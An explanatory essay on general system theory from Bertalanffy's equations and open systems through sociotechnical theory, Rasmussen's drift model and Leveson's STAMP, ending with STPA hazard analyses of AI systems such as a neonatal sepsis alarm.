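# General system theory in AI safety, from Ludwig von Bertalanffy to STAMP and sociotechnical accounts of risk

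## What did Bertalanffy's general system theory claim?

General system theory (GST) is a programme for finding principles that hold for all systems of a given type, whatever the systems are made of. Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1901–1972), an Austrian biologist who studied metabolism and animal growth, proposed it in the 1940s. Researchers studying work organisations and safety engineers later adopted parts of his theory, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence then drew on their work.

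Bertalanffy started from a dispute in biology between mechanists and vitalists. Most biologists of the 1920s were mechanists, who tried to explain an organism by breaking it down into cells, reflexes and chemical reactions. Vitalists thought this could never be enough. Hans Driesch, a vitalist, had found that a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two fused eggs. He argued that physics could not account for this, so a soul-like factor must steer development towards the finished animal. Thermodynamics also seemed to support vitalism, since physical processes tend towards disorder while embryos and evolving species become more ordered. Bertalanffy thought the mechanists had left out organisation and the vitalists had given up on science. He proposed an "organismic" biology, which treats the organism as an organisation of parts and processes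 (Drack, 2015, *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution*).

The general theory grew out of this in stages. Bertalanffy presented the idea at a Chicago seminar in 1937 but left his drafts unpublished because theory had a bad reputation among biologists. In 1940 he published his account of the organism as an open system. His first statement of the general theory reached proofs in 1945, but the journal issue was destroyed in the war. An extract appeared in 1949 and an outline in English in 1950. Most readers know the theory from *General System Theory* (Bertalanffy, 1968), a collection of essays written over some thirty years. He cut repetitions but deliberately left the content unchanged, and the essays do not always agree with one another.

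### A system as a set of equations

A system, for Bertalanffy, is a set of elements that interact, and they interact if each behaves differently in one set of relations than it would in another. To put this into mathematics he gives every element a measurable quantity Q, such as the concentration of a chemical or the number of animals in a species, and writes an equation for how fast each quantity changes:

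dQᵢ/dt = fᵢ(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ), for i = 1, 2, …, n

The rate of change of each quantity depends on all the others, so a change in one affects the rest. Bertalanffy leaves the functions f unspecified to find out what follows regardless of whether the elements are molecules or animals.

If all the rates are zero, nothing changes any more, and the system is in a stationary state. Close to such a state the equations simplify. For two elements, with each Q now measured as a distance from its stationary value, they become:

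dQ₁/dt = a₁₁Q₁ + a₁₂Q₂

dQ₂/dt = a₂₁Q₁ + a₂₂Q₂

Here a₁₂ is the influence of the second element on the first, and a₂₁ is the influence of the first on the second. If both are zero, each element changes as it would alone, and the change in the total is the sum of the separate changes. Bertalanffy calls this independence, or summativity, and his example is a heap of bricks. If they are not zero, the system behaves as a whole.

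All four coefficients together determine whether the system returns to its stationary state after a small disturbance. The solutions are sums of terms of the form e^(λt), where the λs are the roots of an equation formed from the coefficients. The disturbance dies away if every λ is negative and grows if any λ is positive. If a₁₁ and a₂₂ are both −2, either element alone would return to its stationary state. With a coupling of 1 in each direction, the λs are −1 and −3, so the pair returns as well. If the coupling is raised to 3, the λs become 1 and −5, and the disturbance grows even though neither element's own coefficient has changed.

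Bertalanffy uses the same coefficients to describe other biological concepts. If the coefficients that couple the elements shrink over time, the whole gradually becomes a collection of independent parts, which he calls progressive mechanisation. An early embryo can recover from the loss of a region because the rest adjusts, but it loses this ability later, when each region can produce only its own organ. An element with large coefficients in the equations of all the others is a "leading part", and a small change in it changes the entire system.

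Bertalanffy took his main evidence that a general theory exists from the simplest case, a system with one kind of element. The equation dQ/dt = aQ gives exponential growth when a is positive, and it fits bacteria, money at compound interest and the number of publications on the fruit fly. When a is negative, it describes radioactive decay. Adding a term in Q² gives the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and has an upper limit. This curve describes a population with limited food and certain chemical reactions that speed themselves up, and Bertalanffy also applies it to railway networks. He calls this recurrence of one law in unrelated fields isomorphism. He distinguishes it from analogy, a surface likeness between things that follow different laws, such as a growing plant and a growing crystal. He also distinguishes it from explanation, which requires the law specific to each case.

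### Open systems and the entropy balance

Bertalanffy defined a system as closed if no material enters or leaves it, and open if material does. Chemists had mostly studied closed vessels, in which a reaction runs until it reaches equilibrium and can then do no more work. An organism that reached equilibrium would be dead, whereas a living one keeps its composition roughly constant while it takes in food, expels waste, and breaks down and rebuilds its own substance. By his account, the proteins of the human body turn over in little more than a hundred days. Bertalanffy called this condition a steady state. It is away from equilibrium, and the organism needs a continuous supply of energy to maintain it.

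This removes the conflict with thermodynamics. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and the second law requires it to rise or stay constant in a system cut off from its surroundings. (Strictly, the system must exchange no heat either, a condition that Bertalanffy's definition of "closed" leaves out.) For an open system he takes over a balance from the chemist Ilya Prigogine:

dS = dₑS + dᵢS

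The term dᵢS is the entropy that processes inside the system produce, and it is never negative. The term dₑS is the entropy that crosses the boundary, and it may have either sign. If an organism produces 5 units of entropy in an hour and sends out 5 more than it takes in, its own entropy stays constant. If it sends out 7 more than it takes in, its entropy falls by 2 and it becomes more ordered. This is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics because the surroundings gain more entropy than the organism loses.

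The balance shows that order can increase in a living thing, but doesn't explain why it would. Bertalanffy admitted that he knew of no physical law by which self-maintaining systems must form in a soup of organic compounds, or must evolve towards greater organisation once they exist. He also pointed out that nobody had a general thermodynamic test for a steady state comparable to maximum entropy for equilibrium.

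### Equifinality

Driesch's sea urchins raised a different problem, that of reaching one end from several beginnings. Bertalanffy's word for this is equifinality.

A closed vessel cannot fully show equifinality, which means reaching the same final state from different initial conditions. Suppose substance A turns into B and B turns back into A at the same rate. If the vessel starts with 10 units, it ends with 5 of each substance, whether the 10 were all A or all B. If it starts with 20, it ends with 10 of each. The final amounts depend on the initial total because that total never changes. Bertalanffy generalises this into a small theorem that where some total is conserved, the final values of the quantities cannot all be independent of the initial ones.

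In an open system material flows through, and the starting amount can wash out. His own law of animal growth is the clearest case. An animal takes up material through surfaces, such as the lining of the gut, and loses it throughout its bulk. Surface grows as the two-thirds power of weight, so:

dw/dt = ηw^(2/3) − κw

where w is weight, η the rate of building up and κ the rate of breaking down. Take η = 6 and κ = 1. An animal of weight 8 gains 6 × 4 = 24 and loses 8, so it grows. One of weight 343 gains 6 × 49 = 294 and loses 343, so it shrinks. At 216 gain and loss are both 216, and the weight stays put. After nine units of time the light animal has reached about 195 and the heavy one has come down to about 221. The starting weight survives only in a term that fades with time, and the final weight, (η/κ)³, does not contain it.

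The solution of this growth equation can be written in terms of the animal's final size, which makes it look as though the future guides growth. Bertalanffy replied to the vitalists that this is only a rearrangement. The equation that governs growth contains the present weight and two constants, so the process requires no foresight.

This works for weight, but it only partly answers Driesch, because half a sea urchin egg has to produce organs in the right places, and a single number cannot represent their arrangement. Bertalanffy conceded that his general considerations do not explain particular phenomena of life.

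Bertalanffy's evidence from animals includes a growth curve for rats whose growth was stopped at day 50 by withholding vitamins. When experimenters later restored the normal diet, the rats reached the normal final weight. He concluded from such cases that growth rate cannot depend directly on age, since animals of the same age were growing at different rates. That seems right, but the experiment does not single out his law, because any rule by which growth depends on current weight and stops at one stable value would also bring the rats to their normal final weight.

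Equifinality also has a limit that Bertalanffy sometimes left out. In one essay he writes that open systems "must show equifinality" insofar as they reach a steady state, but his derivation covers only simple linear equations, and he says that a general proof is difficult. Elsewhere in the book he notes that a system will in general have several stationary states, some stable and some not. For example, a population that follows dx/dt = x(x − 2)(5 − x) dies out if it starts at 1 but climbs to 5 if it starts at 3. The starting point decides the outcome, however open the population is to its surroundings. Other open systems have no steady state to reach. By Bertalanffy's own account, insect larvae, whose metabolism rises in direct proportion to weight, grow exponentially until metamorphosis.

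### Emergence and hierarchy

Bertalanffy wanted to remove the mysticism from the saying that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. Some properties of a thing, like its weight, come from adding up the parts. Others depend on how the parts are related. For example, two chemical compounds can contain the same atoms but behave differently because the atoms are arranged differently. He calls such properties "new" or "emergent" because one can't find them by studying the parts in isolation. His simplest example is three electrical conductors. One can measure the charge on each separately, but once wires connect them, each charge depends on the whole arrangement.

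Bertalanffy thought that emergent properties could be derived. He writes that the behaviour of a system may be derived from the behaviour of its parts if the relations between them are also known. The runaway behaviour of the pair of elements above is emergent in this sense, because it can't be inferred from the coefficient −2 alone but is fully determined by the four coefficients together. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics, made almost the same point about machines. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* (Drack and Pouvreau, 2015) reproduces a passage in which Ashby observes that knowing how the parts behave is not enough to determine what the whole machine does without the details of how they are coupled.

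The behaviour is hard to derive in practice, because most sets of nonlinear equations cannot be solved by hand and the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly as parts are added. There are over a million ways to draw or omit arrows between five points, and more ways between twenty than there are atoms in the universe.

Bertalanffy wavers on whether the laws of biology reduce to those of physics. In one essay he leaves the question open, in another he calls the hope of reduction "possibly futile and certainly farfetched", and in a third he declines to say that biology is irreducible in principle. This does not affect his account of emergence, which concerns the parts and relations within a given system.

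Bertalanffy describes hierarchy in two ways. Mathematically, each element Q of a system is itself a system with its own elements and equations, as an organ is within a body. He also gives a list of nine levels, adapted from the economist Kenneth Boulding.

| Level | Examples | Theory available in 1968, according to Bertalanffy |
|---|---|---|
| Static structures | Atoms, crystals | Structural formulas, crystallography |
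| Clockworks | Clocks, solar systems | Mechanics |
| Control mechanisms | Thermostats | Feedback and information theory |
| Open systems | Flames, cells | Physics extended to flows of matter |
| Lower organisms | "Plant-like" organisms | Almost none |
| Animals | Creatures with nervous systems, able to learn | Beginnings in the theory of automata |
| Humans | Self-awareness, language | Beginnings of a theory of symbols |
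| Socio-cultural systems | Populations, cultures | Statistical laws, possibly others |
| Symbolic systems | Logic, mathematics, the arts | Rules such as grammar |

The list is, as Bertalanffy said, "impressionistic and intuitive". Organs are parts of bodies, but animals are not made of plants, and thermostats are not made of clocks, so the list ranks things mostly by complexity. Neither version gives an upper level the task of setting limits on the level below, which is what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson later meant by hierarchy.

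### Objections

Bertalanffy's contemporaries called GST trivial. They said it was no more remarkable that the same equation fits bacteria and bank accounts than that two and two make four for apples and galaxies. He replied that the theory was about new problems. Classical science could handle a few causes in isolation, or the average of countless random events, as in a gas. It had little to offer where a large but limited number of elements interact, and these problems needed notions like organisation.

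This is a fair description of a gap in science. But the results he derives in general form, on stationary states and their stability, are properties of differential equations, and he presents them as simple illustrations without rigour. He also weakens his case by listing, as one reason for isomorphism, that the number of simple mathematical expressions is limited, so scientists are bound to reuse them. The exponential and logistic curves look like examples of this.

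A related complaint is that defining a system as "elements in interaction" covers nearly everything. Bertalanffy anticipated this and answered that the definition becomes informative once one adds conditions to the equations. That is true, but most of the information then comes from the added conditions rather than the definition.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi pressed the point much later in an online notebook entry, *General Systems Theory* (1997). He wondered why "a general theory of systems" should sound more respectable than a "theory of things in general". He found many interesting papers in the early issues of the yearbook of the society that Bertalanffy helped to found, but "nothing remotely resembling a general theory of systems". He has since softened some of this, noting in 2024 that his entry ought to separate the loose philosophy he was attacking from the control engineering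 and work on large information systems that went on under similar names. He also now thinks that some of the criticisms in David Berlinski's 1976 polemic, *On Systems Analysis*, are unfair or misreadings, though others still strike him as fully deserved. Shalizi's description of GST as an offshoot of cybernetics is doubtful, since Drack and Pouvreau conclude that the two developed in parallel from different starting points. But his judgement of what the theory achieved does not depend on that history, and it is hard to find general theorems in Bertalanffy's book that would refute it.

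Other critics feared that the theory would produce empty analogies. The standard example was the state as an organism, with citizens as its cells. Bertalanffy agreed that this picture would serve as the foundation of a totalitarian state. He had himself joined the Nazi Party in 1938, and during the war he linked his organismic biology to the party's leadership principle. He defended his theory by arguing that isomorphic systems are alike only in certain respects. The law of gravitation, for example, applies to an apple, a planet and the tides without implying that they are alike in any other way.

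The distinction is sound, and it protects claims whose equations have been written down and checked, but Bertalanffy does not always keep to it. He moves from embryos and nervous systems to the remark that a social structure needs "grouping around certain individuals" to be distinct from others, without showing that his equations for a leading part hold for any actual society. He also argues that the organismic analogy is correct in some respects because simple growth laws fit manufacturing companies and cities. These fits prove very little by the standard he sets in his chapter on animal growth, where he warns that almost any curve can be fitted with three free parameters, and that a fit is not verification unless independent experiments confirm the parameters.

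The last early objection was that GST explains nothing, because nobody could use it to trace how an egg becomes an animal. Bertalanffy answered that it offers what the economist Friedrich Hayek called "explanation in principle", the kind of understanding economists have of markets, even though it doesn't usually make them millionaires.

Bertalanffy had a better answer in his own growth law. From the growth curve of rats, he calculated that they break down 4.5% of their body protein each day. Physiologists at the time put the figure at 0.282%, about sixteen times lower, but isotope measurements published in 1949 gave 4%. For humans, he calculated 1.165 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day. The accepted value was 0.4 to 0.6, and isotope measurements gave 1.3. These were good predictions, but they came from specific assumptions about surfaces, weight and metabolism, none of which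 GST supplies. The objection therefore fails against Bertalanffy's biology but largely holds against GST, which can suggest what kind of model to try but cannot provide its details.

In 1967 Bertalanffy wrote that open-system theory had proved useful for many problems in biology and technology, but that "a warning is necessary against its incautious expansion" into areas that its concepts do not fit. He counted hierarchy and feedback among the notions that apply broadly, to material, psychological and social systems alike, and the open system, which he defined by the exchange of matter, among those that apply only to some. In another essay in the same book, however, he recommends open-system principles for economics and sociology. A company exchanges things with its surroundings, but the entropy balance and the equifinal growth curve can be applied to it only after someone specifies what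 flows through it and at what rates.

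## How did systems theory become a theory of accidents?

Safety engineers drew on Bertalanffy's theory and on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out this field in a 1948 book. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which information about the result of an action returns to whatever controls the action. When a person reaches for a pencil, the nervous system senses how far the hand still has to go and uses this information to close the gap. A ship's steering engine corrects its course in the same way. Wiener and Ashby thought such feedback explained how animals and machines pursue goals.

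Bertalanffy thought feedback explained only part of regulation. A thermostat can regulate a room's temperature, but only after someone has built and wired it. An organism has no outside builder and must constantly replace its own parts, which it can do only through the interactions and flows of an open system. He therefore called regulation that arises directly from the open system "primary" and regulation by feedback, which depends on existing structures, "secondary". He thought feedback modeled the body's control of its temperature well but growth poorly, and he concluded that cybernetics was one branch of general system theory.

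The division is less clear than Bertalanffy suggested. As Drack and Pouvreau note, his differential equations contain feedback in Ashby's sense. In the two-element system described earlier, if a₁₂ and a₂₁ are both nonzero, a change in the first element affects the second, which in turn affects the first. Feedback in this wide sense also occurs in metabolism. Bertalanffy's claim holds only for the narrower sense, in which a device measures a quantity and compares it with a desired value.

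Ashby's thinking was close to Bertalanffy's. He also warned that the concept of feedback is "inadequate in itself" for systems with many internal connections, because one can't treat them as a collection of separate loops. From 1962 to 1964 he was president of the Society for General Systems Research, which Bertalanffy had helped to found.

### Coal mines and the open system

Bertalanffy's ideas reached the study of work through the Tavistock Institute in London. The psychologist Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published its first study of coal mining in 1951. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) describes how the work began. Britain had just nationalised its mines. Output was not keeping up with mechanisation, miners were leaving for factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Under the mechanised "longwall" method, many men worked along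 one coal face, each with a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work, often by coercion.

In 1949 Bamforth went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that small groups in a new seam, the Haighmoor, swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves, as miners had done before mechanisation. Trist saw high productivity, low absenteeism and few accidents there. In later work on such "composite" teams, Trist, Higgin and colleagues describe members who had several skills and shared their pay equally.

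Trist concluded that the machinery had not determined how people had to work. Engineers had usually designed the technology first and then fitted an organisation to it. He proposed treating the workplace as a sociotechnical system, in which output and job satisfaction both depend on how well the people and the equipment fit together. Sociotechnical theorists use the term "joint optimisation" for the search for the best fit. Choosing the best machine and then the best crew for it may give a worse result than choosing both together, since a slightly slower machine might allow a much better way of working.

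The Haighmoor seam was weak evidence for this by itself, because it differed from other seams in more than how work was organised. Better roof control had also made a different mining method possible there. The seam did show that mechanised mining was compatible with self-managing groups.

Bertalanffy's influence on sociotechnical theory is well documented. Trist writes that Bertalanffy's 1950 paper on open systems appeared while the sociotechnical concept was taking shape, and that it drew the researchers' attention to self-regulation and the organisation's environment. He also quotes a 1959 text by his colleague Fred Emery, who cites the same paper. Emery argued that one cannot define when an enterprise reaches a steady state without counting its technology among the "system constants". In Bertalanffy's growth law, the constants η and κ determine the weight at which an animal stops growing,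 and Emery gave machines, materials and territory a similar role in an enterprise. Emery (1980) described his best-known paper with Trist, which distinguishes four types of environment, as a development of the open-system thinking of Bertalanffy and Prigogine.

However, Emery gave no equation for his argument. He did not specify which quantity in an enterprise stays steady or how fast anything flows through it. The Haighmoor observations also came before the theory. Bertalanffy gave the Tavistock researchers a way to describe what they had seen and suggested what to look at next, but his mathematics played no part in the findings.

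### Rasmussen and the drift towards accidents

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and his group at Risø National Laboratory began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. Accident records led them to study operators, then the managers who set the operators' working conditions, and finally the laws that regulate the managers. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) arranges these in a hierarchy, with government at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the hazardous process itself. Laws, rules and plans pass down through the levels, while incident reports, reviews and observations pass up.

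Different academic disciplines study each level, and Rasmussen argued that this hides how the levels interact. One problem is that technology changes faster than management, and management changes faster than law. He noted that regulators in the United States typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules for a hazard, by which time the technology may have changed.

He also proposed a mechanism by which organisations drift into accidents. Workers have some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries. If the work costs too much, the company fails; if it takes too much effort, the staff cannot cope; and if it crosses the limit of acceptable performance, an accident may follow. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Since people constantly try small variations in how they work, both pressures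 gradually move them towards the third.

Safety measures can hide this drift. If a plant has several independent protections, a worker who skips one of them sees no bad result, so the habit spreads. Whether the shortcut is dangerous depends on which other protections have lapsed, often in departments the worker knows nothing about. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate decisions about passenger numbers, cargo, berths and schedules had each made sense locally, but together they left the ship vulnerable to one mistake. He argued that if something had prevented that mistake, another would probably have caused an accident later.

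Widening the safety margin may not help, because people adapt to it and use it up. Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible and letting people practise working near it.

The mechanism is plausible, but most of his evidence comes from investigations of disasters such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl. These investigations can show that cost pressure preceded an accident, but not how often companies under the same pressure stay safe. Predicting a drift would require knowing that rate.

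Rasmussen compares his model to thermodynamics because it describes boundaries and gradients rather than individual paths. The comparison is only an analogy, and his model has no counterpart to Bertalanffy's entropy balance. He also writes that a system is more than the sum of its elements, but he cites nobody for the phrase and presents his approach as control theory.

### STAMP step by step

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined these ideas into the accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She was dissatisfied with models that explain an accident as a chain of events. In 1995, for example, the crew of an American Airlines flight approaching Cali in Colombia asked to fly via a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. This selected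 a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven ways to explain the link between the request and the typing error, including a missed check by the crew, poor training by the airline, and charts that used different codes from the computer. Each fits the events, so an investigator cannot identify one as "the cause" from the events alone.

Event-chain models are weakest at explaining accidents in which no component fails. Leveson's main example is a chemical reactor accident in England that the safety specialist Trevor Kletz described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added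 catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had met its specification.

STAMP starts from the claim that safety is an emergent property. An engineer can test a valve alone and measure its reliability, meaning the probability that it will do what its specification requires. But that test can't show whether the valve is safe, because safety depends on the rest of the plant and the state it is in. For example, freezing a reactor's controls can be harmless when the reactor contains no catalyst but dangerous when it does.

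The next step is to state safety constraints, which are limits on how the parts may behave together. Leveson's constraint for the reactor is that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow into the reactor. She translates this into a rule that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. In STAMP, an accident occurs because a constraint like this was missing or not enforced.

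Taken literally, though, her rule is too weak. If the computer opened the water valve first, added the catalyst a moment later and then froze while the water was still flowing slowly, it would obey the rule and the reactor could still overheat. A sufficient constraint would require enough water to remove the heat that the catalyst releases, even during a fault. STAMP directs the engineer to the relation between the two flows but, like GST, does not supply the subject knowledge, here chemistry, needed to work out how much water is enough.

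Enforcing a constraint requires a control loop. Leveson takes four conditions for control from Ashby: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. The reactor's computer could move both valves and received signals from sensors, but its instructions for handling a fault included no goal for the temperature and did not account for the heat still to come.

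Leveson calls a controller's picture of what it controls a process model. A thermostat needs a model of only one or two variables, whereas air traffic controllers need a complex mental model. A process model has to include the current state of the process, how that state can change, and the relations that must hold between its variables. Accidents happen when the model is wrong. The software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander treated sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, and shut down the descent engines too early. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a display showed that a valve had received its command, and operators thought this meant the valve had moved. Delays cause similar problems, because a controller may be acting on old information or may have to wait for an action to take effect.

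Finally, the loops form levels. Legislatures constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, and so on down to the physical process. Each level needs feedback about whether its constraints are working. Leveson calls this arrangement a control structure. It resembles Rasmussen's hierarchy, which she cites, but she makes two main changes. Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung used control concepts for the upper levels and chains of events for the flow of an accident, whereas Leveson uses control concepts for both. She also adds a second hierarchy for the development of a system, beside the one for its operation, because a design flaw may precede an accident by years.

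The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how the levels connect. A rubber O-ring failed to seal a joint, and hot gas escaped. An investigator using STAMP would also ask why the designers chose that joint, and why the launch went ahead despite O-ring damage on earlier flights and engineers' worries about cold weather.

It is less clear how well a control loop describes the upper levels. A legislature has many conflicting goals, and its members may disagree about what counts as success. Wiener doubted that cybernetics could do much for social problems, because the available data cover short periods and researchers influence what they study. Leveson's control structure diagram also shows which body controls which, but not how strongly or how fast. Without those values, nobody can use Bertalanffy's equations to calculate whether a disturbance will die away or grow.

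### What STAMP owes to Bertalanffy

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) credits Wiener with applying the systems approach to control and communication, and Bertalanffy with developing similar ideas for biology and proposing to combine them into a general theory. But when she explains the concepts, she mostly cites the British systems theorist Peter Checkland.

| Idea in STAMP | Whom Leveson cites | Nearest idea in Bertalanffy |
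|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Checkland | Properties that depend on relations between parts |
| Hierarchy, with each level constraining the one below | Checkland | Levels of organisation, without this constraint |
| Four conditions for control | Ashby | "Secondary" regulation |
| Process model | Roger Conant and Ashby | None |
| Levels from government to physical process | Rasmussen and Svedung | None |
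| Open system | Bertalanffy | Open system, in the strict sense |

Hierarchy and emergence are the parts of STAMP that most resemble GST, but Leveson seems to have taken them from Bertalanffy only indirectly, if at all. Feedback and the conditions for control come from cybernetics, as does the central role of constraints, which reached Leveson through Checkland. Leveson uses the word "sociotechnical" throughout the book, but the chapter on systems theory names none of the Tavistock researchers.

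Leveson names Bertalanffy directly for only one concept, the open system, and she changes its meaning. For Bertalanffy, the flow of matter keeps an organism away from equilibrium. In Leveson's description, exchanges with the environment can throw an open system out of equilibrium, and feedback loops hold it steady. She thus treats the exchange as a disturbance and gives feedback the role that Bertalanffy gave to the flow. In his terms, STAMP is a theory of secondary regulation. That is reasonable for a chemical plant, because engineers build its valves and sensors and the plant does not have to develop them itself.

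Leveson doesn't use Bertalanffy's thermodynamics or his concept of equifinality. Rasmussen's claim that an organisation close to the boundary will have an accident one way or another somewhat resembles equifinality, and Leveson says much the same about the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, where years of cost-cutting had weakened the plant's defences. But neither connects this idea with equifinality or derives it from equations the way Bertalanffy did for growth.

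Leveson and Bertalanffy also differ on emergence. Leveson writes that the emergent properties of a level are "irreducible", whereas Bertalanffy thought one could derive them from the parts and their relations. Her example is ambiguous, since she says that the shape of an apple has no meaning at the level of its cells but is "eventually explainable" by them. Her method needs only Bertalanffy's version. Anyone who knew the reactor's chemistry, the computer's instructions and the timing of the two flows could have derived the overheating. If safety were irreducible in a stronger sense, engineers could not predict a hazard by studying how the components interact, which is what Leveson wants them to do.

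### Perrow's objection

The American sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar premises. After Three Mile Island, he argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with two features. The first, interactive complexity, means that components can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The second, tight coupling, means that a change in one part rapidly affects others. Small failures then combine and spread before operators can work out what is happening. Safety devices add complexity and may cause new accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

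Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this but reject the conclusion. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding backup components and protective devices. They agree that redundancy often fails. In an example Leveson had given earlier, a NASA experimental aircraft had two versions of its control software, and every software problem in flight testing came from the system that managed the redundancy, not from the control software itself. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. They also don't need to foresee every accident, since lifeboats help no matter why a ship sinks.

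This is a good reply to the claim that every safety measure adds complexity. It is a weaker reply to the claim that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents, because several of the remedies work by making the system simpler or more loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Some researchers had used air traffic control and aircraft carriers as counterexamples to Perrow, but Dulac and colleagues answer that these systems are loosely coupled and so support his argument.

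They also say that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they don't survey designs to support this. Their example of the space shuttle suggests how hard it can be. The shuttle always flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing a launch despite a possible unresolved problem, and engineers had failed for two decades to stop foam from breaking off its fuel tank. Dulac and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk in such cases as a moral and political question that engineers can inform but not settle. Perrow's advice not to build the system is one possible answer.

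## What does this kind of hazard analysis find in AI systems?

STAMP explains how accidents happen. To find hazards before an accident, Leveson and her MIT colleague John Thomas developed a four-step procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to three AI systems. One is an alarm that a Dutch project is designing for preterm infants. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate an infant's risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm is meant to warn clinicians before they would suspect sepsis themselves, so they can test and treat the infant sooner.

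### The four steps, applied to a sepsis alarm

The analyst first names losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. For the alarm, these are the death or injury of an infant, wasted time, damage to a physician's reputation, and a breach of patient privacy. The analyst then names hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that a clinician misdiagnoses an infant.

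The next step is to draw the control structure, with control actions going down and feedback coming up. During data preparation, all the controllers are people, such as the data processing team and the hospital's database manager, and they control the dataset. When the alarm is in use, its place in the diagram depends on the hospital's rules. It is feedback to physicians if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, it controls them and belongs above them.

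In the third step, the analyst goes through every control action and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four ways, shown here for the action of giving an infant antibiotics:

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | An infant with sepsis gets no antibiotics |
| Given when harmful | An infant without sepsis gets antibiotics |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Treatment starts too late |
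| Given for the wrong duration | Treatment stops too soon |

The same questions apply to the people who build the alarm. Rismani and colleagues noticed that the data processing team could choose input variables that reveal a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on these would partly learn to detect that suspicion, which is useless for warning clinicians who don't yet suspect sepsis. Ordinary accuracy tests could miss this problem because the test data would contain the same variables, so the model would score well.

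Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely. A physician might order the wrong test because they don't understand what set off the alarm. A team might build a model on data that another group collected earlier, with no way to ask that group about it. The analyst turns each scenario into a requirement. For the alarm, one requirement could be that clinicians check when and why hospital staff record each variable.

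### What the three case studies found

The other two systems were a reinforcement learning program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues met regularly with two researchers for the insulin study. For the image generators, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

The researchers listed 14 losses across the three systems. Only two concerned death or injury, while seven concerned performance, such as lost time or money, and five were social harms, such as a loss of privacy or creative diversity. They drew nine control diagrams, five of which cover data collection or model development rather than the models' use. They sorted the unsafe control actions into three types but gave no total for these or for the hazards.

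The most common type was a malfunction, such as an insulin pump that releases too little insulin. Older methods look for malfunctions too. Another type was a poor design decision or misuse, such as developers setting a bad threshold for a filter that blocks harmful images. The last was poor communication or coordination. For example, developers might receive the wrong safety requirements, or have no time to meet them before a launch. Testing a finished model might reveal that it produces harmful images, but not that the analyst responsible for reviewing the dataset had run out of time.

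The study shows that STPA can be applied to AI with small changes, but not that it finds more than other methods, because nobody analysed the same systems with another method or compared the predicted hazards with later accidents. The lead author carried out the analyses, and her co-authors and outside experts checked them.

Similar evidence comes from software already in use. In a 2025 MIT technical report, Thomas, Leveson and two colleagues applied STPA to health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including programs that support clinical decisions. They identified seven recurring weaknesses, among them feedback that arrived late or that nobody used, and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for.

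### The case for system safety in AI

Roel Dobbe, a co-author of the three case studies, had made the general argument two years earlier in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applied seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI. He objected that research on AI safety concentrated on the model and its objective and neglected the people and institutions around it. For example, developers may adjust a model that predicts crime until its outputs meet a standard of fairness. If police still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, the new arrest data will bring the bias back.

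One of Dobbe's examples resembles the chemical reactor accident, in which every component met its specification. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the car's designers had not built the system to identify a crossing truck, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concluded that the car needed constraints on when drivers could use Autopilot, as well as better vision.

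Dobbe also analysed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He applied the four conditions for control that Leveson took from Ashby. The system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and included no model of what a false accusation would do to a family.

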